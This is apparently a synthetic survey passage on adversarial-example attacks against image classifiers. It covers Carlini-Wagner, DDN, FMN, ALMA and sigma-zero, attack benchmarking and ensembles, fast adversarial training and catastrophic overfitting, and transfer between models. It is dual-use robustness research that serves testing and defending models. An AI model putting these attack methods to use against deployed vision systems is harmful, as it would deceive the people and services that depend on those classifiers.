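In the three-class example, the first L2 attack on B changes the pixels by 0.12 and 0.16. The gradients have sizes 3 and 4, so the pixels contribute 0.36 and 0.64. The method fixes the first pixel, which contributes less, and tries again with only the second. Changing that pixel by 0.25 reaches B. No attack is possible with both pixels fixed, so the answer is one pixel.

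Ranking pixels only by the size of their change is simpler, but it left 1.5 times as many pixels changed in Carlini and Wagner's tests. The paper's formula picks the pixel with the smallest signed product of gradient and change. Useful changes have negative products, so this would remove the most useful pixel first. Carlini's (2016) *l0_attack.py* uses absolute values, which gives the intended order.

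To save time, each round starts from the previous round's image. The code starts with a small c, doubles it whenever the attack fails, and stops once c passes two million. It can also fix several pixels per round, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number of pixels still changed. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have changed, it can fix nine in one round.

The method finds a set of pixels that it cannot shrink further, but a different set might be smaller. The method never frees a pixel once it has fixed it.

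### Limiting the largest change

For L-infinity, Carlini and Wagner got very poor results when they minimised the obvious objective, the largest change plus c times the loss. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The norm depends only on the larger change, so its gradient reduces that one and does not limit the other. The next step may leave the changes at 0.49 and 0.50, and the search can keep alternating between the two pixels indefinitely without reducing both.

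Their attack penalises every change above a threshold τ (tau), by the amount that it exceeds τ:

c·f(x + r) + Σ max(|rᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. If the attack succeeds with every change below τ, the next round multiplies τ by 0.9 and starts from the current image. Otherwise the search ends. All the large changes now shrink together, which stops the swapping.

For target B in the example, the true L-infinity distance is 0.143. After 18 reductions τ is 0.150, so the attack can still succeed, but the 19th reduction lowers τ to 0.135, which is below the true distance. The result therefore lies between 0.143 and 0.150. Even with perfect inner searches, the steps in τ can make the result up to 11% too large.

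Some software uses the Carlini-Wagner name for a different attack. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes the toolbox's "Carlini & Wagner L-infinity" method, which takes a budget ε from the user and searches for an adversarial example within it. This is a fixed-budget attack, so its output does not estimate the smallest distance at which an adversarial example exists.

### Saving the image

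Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but these attacks treat the values as continuous. Saving the result rounds them, which can undo an attack that stops just past the decision boundary.

In the three-class example, an attack targeting B might end at (0.5201, 0.6602), where B leads by 0.001. This point is about (132.6, 168.3) on the 0 to 255 scale. Rounding to the nearest whole numbers gives (133, 168), where A and B tie. Dropping the decimals gives (132, 168), where A leads by 0.012.

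Carlini and Wagner repair such failures with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. Raising the first pixel to 134 gives B a lead of 0.012, at a distance of 0.202. They report that the repair never failed, and their success rates are for rounded images.

Rounding matters more for small changes. A fast gradient change of 0.1 moves each pixel value by about 25 whole-number steps, so a rounding error of up to half a step rarely matters. The average untargeted L2 change on Inception v3 was 0.32, which would be about a sixth of a step per value if spread evenly over the network's 268,203 inputs. Because the original pixel values are whole numbers, rounding would erase that change. Real changes are uneven, so some survive, but the rounded image can be quite different from the one the optimiser found.

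The largest single change also can't be smaller than one step, or 0.0039. Carlini and Wagner write that their L-infinity attack can give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. But the average largest change they report is 0.004 (about 1 step) for the easiest target, 0.006 (about 1.5 steps) for a random one and 0.01 (about 2.5 steps) for the least likely, so one-step changes are enough for some targets but not all.

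*DMS* (2024), a newer repair, rounds each fractional value up or down according to the gradient of the target's loss, then moves a selected 20% of the pixels by one more step in case the attack still fails. In the example, brightening either pixel helps B, so both round up to (133, 169), which puts B ahead by 0.016 without a search.

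## Faster minimum-distance attacks and how they rank

Most of the Carlini-Wagner attack's computation goes into searching for the trade-off constant c, which is needed because no single value suits every image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the attack on MNIST in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* and found that the best c ranged from 1/2048 to 32 depending on the image, with adversarially trained models often needing larger values. Later attacks avoid this search by adjusting either the size of the change or the weight on the loss during a single run.

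### DDN: shrink after success, grow after failure

Rony's group called their attack Decoupled Direction and Norm, or DDN. It keeps the altered image at a set L2 distance from the original, called the radius, and changes that radius after every step. The targeted version repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the target's cross-entropy at the current image, scale it to length α, and subtract it from the change.
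2. Multiply the radius by 0.95 if the current image has the target label, and by 1.05 if it doesn't.
3. Stretch or shrink the whole change to the new radius, then clip the pixels to their valid range.

The attack uses the gradient only to choose the direction of the change, and sets its size based on success or failure. Scaling the gradient also solves the problem that cross-entropy gradients can be very small at one stage of an attack and large at another. The radius starts at 1, and α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run. A hundred cuts of 5% would reduce the radius to 0.006, about one and a half colour steps out of 255, so a 100-step run can find even the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image.

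In the three-class example, with label C left out of the loss, every gradient points straight at B. The radius first grows to 1.05, where the attack succeeds, and then shrinks to 0.203 by step 33. The next cut takes it to 0.193, which is too small for the attack to succeed. The attack then alternates between success and failure, and each pair of updates multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. By step 45 the radius is 0.2004, just above the true distance of 0.2.

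On real networks, 100 steps of DDN nearly matched the full Carlini-Wagner attack. These are the mean L2 distances for targeted attacks, where the hardest target is the one that took the largest change for each image:

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner, all targets | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps | Carlini-Wagner, hardest target | DDN, 1,000 steps, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.95 | 2.54 | 2.53 |
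| CIFAR-10 | 0.280 | 0.293 | 0.287 | 0.391 | 0.405 |
| ImageNet | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 2.22 | 1.22 |

The ImageNet row is the least reliable, because Rony and colleagues copied its Carlini-Wagner figures from the 2016 paper instead of running the attack on their own images. They ran both Carlini-Wagner and DDN in a separate untargeted test on 1,000 ImageNet images. Carlini-Wagner took over 35 hours and gave a mean distance of 0.47. DDN with 100 steps took under ten minutes and gave 0.38, though it failed on four images.

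Carlini-Wagner did much worse when it was also limited to 100 steps. Against the hardest MNIST target, it succeeded on 70% of images with four short rounds of search over c and on 32% with a fixed c, while DDN succeeded on every image.

### FMN: the same idea in other norms

DDN works only in L2. Stretching a change to a set radius makes no sense in L0, for instance, because multiplying every entry by a constant doesn't alter how many pixels have changed. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) replaced the stretching with a projection, which cuts a change down only if it exceeds the radius. In L0, the projection keeps only the largest entries.

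Their attack, FMN, also has a better rule for the radius:

- Before the first success, set it to the size of the current change plus the logit gap divided by the dual norm of the gap's gradient.
- After a failure that follows an earlier success, multiply it by 1 + γ.
- After a success, multiply it by 1 − γ, or use the smallest successful distance so far if that is smaller.

The first rule is the distance formula for a linear classifier, so FMN doesn't need a starting radius. For target B in the three-class example, it immediately gives 0.2 in L2 and 0.143 in L-infinity. In the curved example, it gives 0.530, the length of DeepFool's first step. DeepFool stops there, but FMN keeps shrinking the radius and turning the change towards a closer part of the boundary. The factor γ starts at 0.05 or 0.3 and falls to 0.0001, so the swings across the boundary get smaller.

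FMN steps along the gradient of the logit gap, and scales each step to a set L2 length regardless of which norm it is minimising. It can also start from an image that already has the target label, in which case it first searches the line between the original image and that one for a point near the boundary.

Pintor and colleagues compared attacks at 1,000 forward passes, trying 10 to 16 settings or starting points for each image and keeping the best result. On two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks, the median targeted L2 distances were 1.03 and 1.21 for FMN, 1.09 and 1.29 for DDN, and 1.08 and 1.27 for Carlini-Wagner. With one setting for all images, they rose to 1.09 and 1.28 for FMN, 1.11 and 1.31 for DDN, and 1.36 and 2.90 for Carlini-Wagner. Much of the newer attacks' advantage over Carlini-Wagner is therefore that they need less tuning.

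FMN did worse than DDN on an MNIST model trained for provable robustness, with a median targeted distance of 1.85 compared with 1.33. Pintor's group suggests that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN's first steps. FMN's gains were largest in L1, where the main competing attacks used slower projections or needed an adversarial starting point.

### Updating the weight during the attack

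Another group of attacks uses a weighted sum of distance and loss, as the penalty method does, but solves for the weight λ along with the image. These attacks raise λ while the image lacks the target label and lower it once the image has it. In the three-class example, λ should settle at 0.08, the threshold that Carlini and Wagner's outer search approaches through separate runs.

In optimisation terms, the change to the image is the primal variable and the weight is the dual variable. *PDPGD* (2021), by Matyasko and Chau, updates both at every step, changing the image to lower the weighted sum and the weight to raise it. For norms without a smooth gradient, the attack adds a proximal step, which reduces the norm directly. In L1, this step moves every entry of the change towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.05, a change of (0.03, 0.16) becomes (0, 0.11), so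 small entries disappear. PDGD, a simpler version for L2, leaves out the proximal step.

The reported gains over DDN in L2 were modest. The distance was 0.38 compared with DDN's 0.40 on an ordinary network, and 2.10 compared with 2.28 on one trained against L-infinity attacks.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, used a penalty that becomes steeper the further the attack is from success. Let y be a rescaled logit gap that is positive until the attack succeeds, let μ be the current weight, and let ρ control how sharply the penalty rises. The penalty is

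- μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 if y is zero or positive
- μy/(1 − ρy) if y is negative

The slope of this curve at the current y becomes the proposed new weight. With μ = ρ = 1, the proposal is 2.125 at y = 0.5 and 0.444 at y = −0.5. Using the proposal directly made the weight spike, so the 1,000-step version of the attack, ALMA, adds 90% of the old weight to 10% of the proposal. On one MNIST image, this smoothing reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also multiplies ρ by 1.2 if ten steps pass with little progress and the attack has not yet succeeded.

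The table shows untargeted median L2 distances from the same paper, averaged over three models per dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Queries per image on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, nine rounds of up to 1,000 steps | 0.40 | 0.57 | about 16,000 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.42 | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| FMN, 1,000 steps | 0.40 | 0.36 | 2,000 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 0.40 | 0.38 | 200 |
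| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 0.38 | 0.35 | 2,000 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, repeated at different budgets | 0.38 | 0.34 | about 10,700 |

ALMA did less well in L1. Its median distance on ImageNet was 12.1, compared with 7.6 for FMN, although FMN failed on about 6% of images. ALMA's main attraction is that it can minimise any distance with a usable gradient, including measures of visible colour difference.

### Sigma-zero: counting pixels smoothly

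Cinà, Villani and colleagues introduced sigma-zero in 2024 for attacks that change as few pixel values as possible. They replace the exact count with a smooth approximation, the sum of

rᵢ² / (rᵢ² + σ)

over all pixel values. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.25 counts as 0.98 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack lowers this sum together with a misclassification loss, and after each step sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises after a success and falls after a failure, much as DDN's radius shrinks and grows. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which permanently fixes the pixels it removes, sigma-zero can bring a pixel back.

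### Scoring attacks at equal cost

Papers that introduce attacks usually use different models, settings and computation limits, so their tables are hard to combine. *AttackBench* gives every attack at most 2,000 queries per image. It wraps the model in a program that counts forward and backward passes and keeps the closest adversarial example found, even if the attack returns a different one. Attacks with a fixed perturbation budget must split the 2,000 queries among about ten runs at different budgets.

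For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any attack found. Together these distances give a robustness curve called the frontier, which is the best available estimate of the true curve. An attack's score depends on how much larger the area under its own curve is:

score = (F − area under the attack's curve) / (F − area under the frontier)

F is the area for an attack that never succeeds. All three areas stop at the budget where the frontier reaches zero accuracy. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known distance on every image.

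Suppose three correctly classified images have best distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and an attack finds 0.1, 0.25 and 0.3. Each area is the average distance, which is 0.2 for the frontier and 0.217 for the attack. F is 0.3, so the score is (0.3 − 0.217)/(0.3 − 0.2), or 83%. If the third distance were 3 instead of 0.3, the same error on the second image would give a score of 99%. A few very robust images can push all the scores close to 100%, so a gap of one percentage point may matter more than it seems.

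These attacks had the highest average scores on five CIFAR-10 models:

| Norm | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | sigma-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD for L1, 90.9% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% |
| L-infinity | targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Auto-PGD, 97.5% |

Minimum-distance attacks did not take every top place in L-infinity, where the basic iterative method from 2016 came third with 94.6% once the benchmark ran it at several budgets. All of these results count any wrong label as a success, so they don't directly rank attacks by how well they reach one chosen label.

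The older L2 attacks scored much lower. Averaged over the five models, the published scores are 82% for the best Carlini-Wagner implementation and 65% for the worst, compared with 41% for the best version of DeepFool and 38% for a single gradient step. But the query limit allows Carlini-Wagner only about 1,000 steps across all its rounds, whereas Carlini's own code allows 90,000. Its score therefore shows that it is inefficient, but doesn't show that it finds poor examples when given enough time.

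An attack's score can also vary widely between models, which an average doesn't show. ALMA scored more than 98% on two of the five models but 38% on one whose defence obscures its gradients, where DeepFool scored about 1%. Scores also depend on an attack's settings. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs Auto-PGD from five random starts by default, while the original code uses one. The extra runs used up the query limit, and its L1 score fell from 91% to 26%.

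*AttackBench* shares several authors with the papers that introduced some of the attacks it ranks highly, including DDN, FMN and sigma-zero. The benchmark's code is public, so others can check the results or add their own attacks.

### Combining the solvers

No single attack found the smallest distance on every image. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues studied how to divide a limited number of queries among several attacks. They tested 30 defended models on 1,000 images each. Each attack could run for up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. It could also restart from up to five random points, where the solver allowed it, or target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.

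They also turned Auto-PGD into a minimum-distance attack by adding FMN's method of adjusting the radius. The resulting attack sets its first radius with the linear formula, scales its steps with the radius, and returns to the best adversarial example whenever it halves its step size.

To build an ensemble, their program repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average score most per extra query. It used 17 of the models to make these choices, leaving 13 for testing. The largest ensembles divided their 12,000 queries as follows:

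| Norm | Queries per solver | Queries for targeted runs |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | sigma-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 | 5,200 |
| L1 | Auto-PGD 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 | 0 |
| L2 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; Auto-PGD 2,900 | 4,700 |
| L-infinity | Auto-PGD 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 | 100 |

DDN is missing from the L2 ensemble, although it had the highest L2 score in *AttackBench*. An attack with a high average score can still add little to an ensemble if the other attacks already find equally close examples on the same images. ALMA had a much lower average score in *AttackBench* but received a quarter of the L2 queries.

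The targeted runs helped most in L0 and L2, where they received about 40% of the queries, but only in large ensembles. The 4,000-query ensembles included no targeted runs. Scionis's group did not test the same ensembles without them, so it is unclear how much the targeted runs reduced the measured distances.

The tiny share for targeted runs in L-infinity is surprising, because Croce and Hein found that aiming Auto-PGD at the leading wrong labels helped on almost every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet model. The difference may be because they measured accuracy at a single budget, while the ensembles were built to improve the whole curve.

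### Comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, on the 13 test models. The table shows the number of models on which the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | By score over the whole curve | By accuracy at the usual budget | AutoAttack's queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 | 219 to 3,682 |
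| L2 | 12 | 13 | 372 to 7,006 |
| L-infinity | 10 | 5 | 192 to 6,691 |

The comparison by score favours the ensembles because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks that they draw on. With enough queries, an ensemble would reach 100% automatically. AutoAttack was not in the pool, and the group had to estimate its curve by running it at ten budgets and joining the points with straight lines.

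Accuracy at the standard budget has neither problem, although it suits AutoAttack's fixed-budget design. On this measure, the ensembles reduced accuracy in L2 by 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack on average, and by about 5 points more on one ImageNet model. They were 0.6 points better in L1 and 0.2 points worse in L-infinity. AutoAttack is therefore still a good choice for a single L-infinity figure at the standard budget, and it needs fewer queries. The ensembles are more useful in L2, or when the tester wants the whole curve.

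### Choosing a solver in L1

An October 2026 study gives another reason to run more than one solver in L1. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far an L1 attack could change any single colour value. They also ran the attacks without this limit, on ordinary models, with a total L1 budget of 4 for the small images and 20 for ImageNet:

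| Model | Auto-PGD for L1 | FMN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 63.5% | 76.0% |

Auto-PGD did slightly or moderately better than FMN on the small images, but FMN did far better on the vision transformer. Limiting the change in each colour value to 4/255 raised Auto-PGD's success on the transformer from 63.5% to 67.3%. Every image allowed under the limit was also allowed without it, so the unrestricted attack must have missed adversarial examples within its budget. Shirian and colleagues attribute such increases to each attack's limited computation.

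### Ranking models by the whole curve

Because the order of the models changes with the budget, Scionis and colleagues propose ranking them by the area under the whole curve. They divide each model's area by that of a hypothetical model whose distance for each image is the largest measured on any real model. Most of these rankings stayed the same between 4,000 and 12,000 queries.

A model's rank still depends heavily on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first in L-infinity came 13th in L0, 14th in L1 and 16th in L2, out of 20. A model trained against L1 attacks came first in L1 and third in L2, but 16th in L-infinity.

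The curves can also reduce the computation needed to compare a new model with an established one. More queries can only lower a measured curve, so if the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established model's curve after 12,000, a tester can reject the new model without running the other 8,000. This assumes that the established model's curve is accurate, but that curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it.

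## One step or many: success, distance, cost and transfer

Most rankings of attacks count any wrong label as a success, which hides the main weakness of one-step attacks, their difficulty in producing a chosen label. Carlini and Wagner measured this weakness in 2016 by running three L-infinity attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest ε that produced the required label, with no limit on the size of the change. An attack failed only if they found no such ε.

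| Required label | One sign step | Iterative sign steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.004) |
| Random target | 2% (0.064) | 99% (0.01) | 100% (0.006) |
| Least likely label | 0% | 98% (0.03) | 100% (0.01) |

The numbers in brackets are the largest change to any pixel value, averaged over successful attacks only. In the first row, all three attacks needed a change of about one colour step, the smallest an image file can store, so their distances could not differ much.

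### Why a target makes one step fail

These failures must have come from stepping in the wrong direction, unless the search over ε was very coarse. One long step can jump over a narrow target region, but a finer search would also have tried a shorter step that landed inside it.

This happens, for example, if a label D with logit x₁ + 5x₂ − 4 replaces C in the three-class example. At (0.4, 0.5), D's logit is −1.1, slightly below B's −1. A sign step towards D raises both pixels by ε, which raises D's logit by 6ε and B's by 7ε. B therefore stays ahead of D for every ε, although D's region is only 0.209 away in L-infinity distance.

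Iterative steps of 0.05 do reach D. The first step raises both pixels, which makes B more probable and reverses the sign of the first pixel's gradient. The next five steps lower the first pixel and keep raising the second, ending at (0.2, 0.8), where the logits are 0.2 for D, 0 for A and −0.4 for B.

The failed one-step attack on D would still count as an untargeted success, because B overtakes A at ε = 0.143. A targeted attack must also make the target score higher than every other wrong label, and ImageNet has 998 of them. The one-step attack did better on random targets when there were only ten labels, succeeding on 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images. Against the hardest target, it succeeded on 0% and 1% respectively. The iterative attack succeeded every time on both datasets.

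Iterative sign steps also came close to the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity distances on small images. For random targets, the iterative attack averaged 0.19 on MNIST and 0.014 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.16 and 0.013 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. For the easiest CIFAR-10 target, the iterative attack needed less distortion (0.0078 compared with 0.0092), although Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks needed less in every case. Their L-infinity attack had a clear advantage mainly on ImageNet.

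Their L0 attack was a bigger improvement over the earlier method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which chooses two pixels at a time that raise the target's score and lower the others. For random MNIST targets, the earlier method changed 45 or 56 pixels on average, depending on the version, compared with 16 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On ImageNet, the earlier method would have to compare about 2³⁶ pairs of values at each step, so Carlini and Wagner counted it as failing. Their attack reached random ImageNet targets by changing 410 pixels on average, and the least likely label by changing 5,200.

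### Distance and running time

DeepFool's 2015 evaluation compared attacks on distance and time when any wrong label would do. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 length of the change by the L2 length of the image and averaged the result:

| Network | DeepFool | One sign step | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 in 110 ms | 1.0 in 20 ms | 0.25 in over 4 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 in 1,100 ms | 0.12 in 180 ms | 0.024 in over 50 s |
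| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 in 800 ms | 0.047 in 80 ms | not reported |

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool took ten times as long as one fast gradient sign step and found changes about 25 times smaller. Its main advantage over L-BFGS was speed. On the CIFAR-10 network, the two methods found changes of almost the same size, but L-BFGS took at least 45 times as long.

The comparison makes the sign step look worse than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for all the images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so images close to the boundary were changed much more than necessary. Measuring distance in L2 also puts the sign step at a disadvantage. When the group used L-infinity distance instead, DeepFool's advantage on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks shrank from 3.5–5 times to 2–3 times.

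DeepFool in turn did much worse than Carlini-Wagner. These are the average L2 distances that Carlini and Wagner report for the easiest target, or on ImageNet for any wrong label:

| Dataset | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 |

The CIFAR-10 gap may be partly due to how misclassified images were counted. The classifier already got a fifth of the images wrong, and these count as distance zero for Carlini-Wagner, but DeepFool would still have had to perturb them. If so, the gap on the remaining images was closer to a factor of four than five.

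Carlini and Wagner reported that finding these shorter distances took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, and about 10 times as long as iterative sign steps. They declined to give exact times because running hundreds of attacks at once on a graphics processor had sped up some implementations by 10 to 100 times and not others. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is short enough for an attacker with one image but adds up for a tester with 10,000.

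### Are sign steps really faster?

Iterative sign attacks are reputed to be fast, and Ozbulak and colleagues tested this by comparing the losses behind L-BFGS, iterative sign steps and Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet. When they multiplied every gradient by the same constant, the sign attack reached the target in 80 steps on average, compared with 114 for plain cross-entropy and 126 for the margin loss.

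But the sign steps were also much larger. When the group scaled each step to the same total absolute change, sign steps became the slowest, at 116 steps compared with 55 for plain cross-entropy and 95 for the margin loss.

The second test isn't neutral either, because it holds the L1 size of each step constant, and sign steps are least efficient in that norm. They are the right choice for an L-infinity budget but a poor one for other norms. For target C in the three-class example, a total change of 0.1 raises C's logit by 0.85 if it is split equally between the pixels, as in a sign step, and by 0.99 if it is split in proportion to the gradient. If the limit is instead 0.1 on each pixel, the sign step raises the logit by 1.7 and the proportional step by 1.41.

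Sign steps also leave a more recognisable pattern. Ozbulak and colleagues trained networks to tell altered images from genuine ones, using one kind of attack at a time. AlexNet detected 94% of the sign examples but only 30% of the plain cross-entropy ones. ResNet-152, a much deeper network, detected at least 94% of the examples from each kind of attack.

### Training on one-step examples

Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch, so a fast attack is especially attractive. But the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step examples gained almost no protection against iterative attacks. At a budget of 16/255, it had 73.9% accuracy against the one-step attack used in training and 1.5% against the iterative version. Against the untargeted iterative attack, its accuracy was 23.2%, slightly below an ordinary network's 25.9%.

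The size of the training examples matters too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took finished networks and trained them for five more passes on altered images only. With DeepFool's images, the measured distance to the boundary rose by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on a CIFAR-10 network. With one-step sign images it sometimes fell, and ordinary test error rose on every network:

| Network | Clean images | DeepFool images | Sign-step images |
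|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The group suspected that the sign-step changes were too large. They tested this by doubling and tripling DeepFool's changes before training, and robustness fell. However, they reused the same altered images in all five passes instead of attacking the updated network, and they measured the gain with DeepFool, so the improvement might have been smaller against a stronger attack.

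### Catastrophic overfitting

In 2020, one-step training began to look workable. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, started each training step from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. They tested the resulting CIFAR-10 networks with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts, at a budget ε of 8/255:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
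|---|---|---|---|
| One step of ε from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| One step of ε from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 2ε from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

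Wong and colleagues called the failure behind the zeros catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the exact attack it trains on and loses nearly all its resistance to stronger ones. They say their method is as effective as training with PGD. That is true compared with the 45.8% that Mądry's group reported in 2017, but seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups scored 4.6 points higher than their method.

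Some researchers suspected that one-step examples were too uniform, since every pixel moves by exactly ε. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found evidence against this. Many-step training with deliberately less varied examples gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% with standard examples. The paper explains that a random start helps by making the final change smaller, which keeps it where the linear approximation is more accurate.

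This fits the table well, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a pixel's change starts at a random value between −ε and ε, moves one step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and is clipped to the limit if it goes past. Its root-mean-square size is then 0.82ε for a step of ε and 0.89ε for a step of 1.25ε. A step of 2ε always reaches the limit, so the change is the full ε again, and the collapse returned at this setting.

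A random start often only delays the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed it on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th. At larger budgets, a random start does not prevent the collapse.

### Fast training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since proposed many fixes. According to the review in *SORA*, some add more noise and some adjust the step for each image. Others penalise differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images.

 

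Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods using the same network, training schedule and data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| One step from a random start | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| One step with label information removed (2025) | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
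| One step with matched outputs (NuAT) | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| Many steps, with averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

The best one-step methods came within half a point of many-step training while taking about 40% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset of small photographs, the label-removal method, which Pan helped develop, was slightly ahead, at 19.88% compared with 19.77%.

The benchmark's averages can hide a collapse, because Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that did best against ten steps of PGD on held-out images. This is why plain one-step training scores 37% instead of zero. The variation between runs is a better sign of collapse, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points for random-start training and 25.3 points for another method, ELLE. NuAT did very well on CIFAR-10 but scored only 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet.

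Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse by saving a plain one-step network every few batches. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data, and most of the fall took only 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose during the same period. Accuracy under a three-step attack also rose, to 86%, while accuracy under the ten-step attack was falling, so the three-step attack gave no warning of the collapse.

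A running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout, at 44% to 46%. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, Pan found that the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The loss therefore provides almost no signal to move the weights back towards the robust ones.

To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. When added to a training method that had collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs, this prevented collapse in all four runs and gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, level with many-step training. It did not work for plain one-step training, where the average eventually drifts too.

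### Transfer to other models

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer in 2013 by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training separate networks on them. They made L-BFGS examples that fooled one network every time, then tested them on the others. A network with a different design trained on the same half misclassified 26.2% of them. When the design was the same but the network was trained on the other half, the error rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size.

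Stretching the changes from 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised those error rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size still caused errors on less than 3% of images. The three-class example suggests why stretching helps. Suppose a second model has −4.4 instead of −4.2 in B's formula. The smallest change that reaches B on the first model leaves B's logit at −0.2 on the second, but a change just over 20% longer fools both. Minimum-distance attacks stop at the boundary of one model, so their examples are poor candidates for transfer.

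In the group's larger comparison of six MNIST models, the linear model with the strongest weight decay got 21.2% of the unaltered training images wrong. Its error rates of 21% to 35% on examples made for other models are therefore weaker evidence of transfer than they appear.

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step examples transferred best. They made examples on one Inception v3 at a budget of 16/255 and tested them on a second Inception v3 with different starting weights, and on Inception v4:

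| Attack | Errors on the source | Errors on the second v3 | Errors on v4 | Transfer rate to the second v3 | Transfer rate to v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One untargeted step | 65% | 52% | 45% | 56% | 47% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 51% | 42% | 46% | 33% |
| Iterative least likely label | 100% | 32% | 27% | 13% | 9% |

The transfer rate includes only images that the source model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. This favours the one-step attack, whose successes are fewer and probably come from more fragile images. Over all images, the one-step and basic iterative attacks caused almost the same number of errors on the second Inception v3. The least-likely-label attack transferred badly when judged against the error rate of an ordinary Inception v3 on clean images, which is about 22%.

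Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks fit their changes too closely to one network, but later work showed that this can be avoided. Dong's momentum attack, for example, more than doubled the success of iterative examples on Inception v4. *Perturbation Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in the Spatial Domain*, an undated poster by Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, also shows that stronger attacks don't always transfer less. From ResNet-50 to VGG16, the transfer rate was 38% for Carlini-Wagner, compared with 20% for both L-BFGS and iterative sign steps, with changes of similar size.

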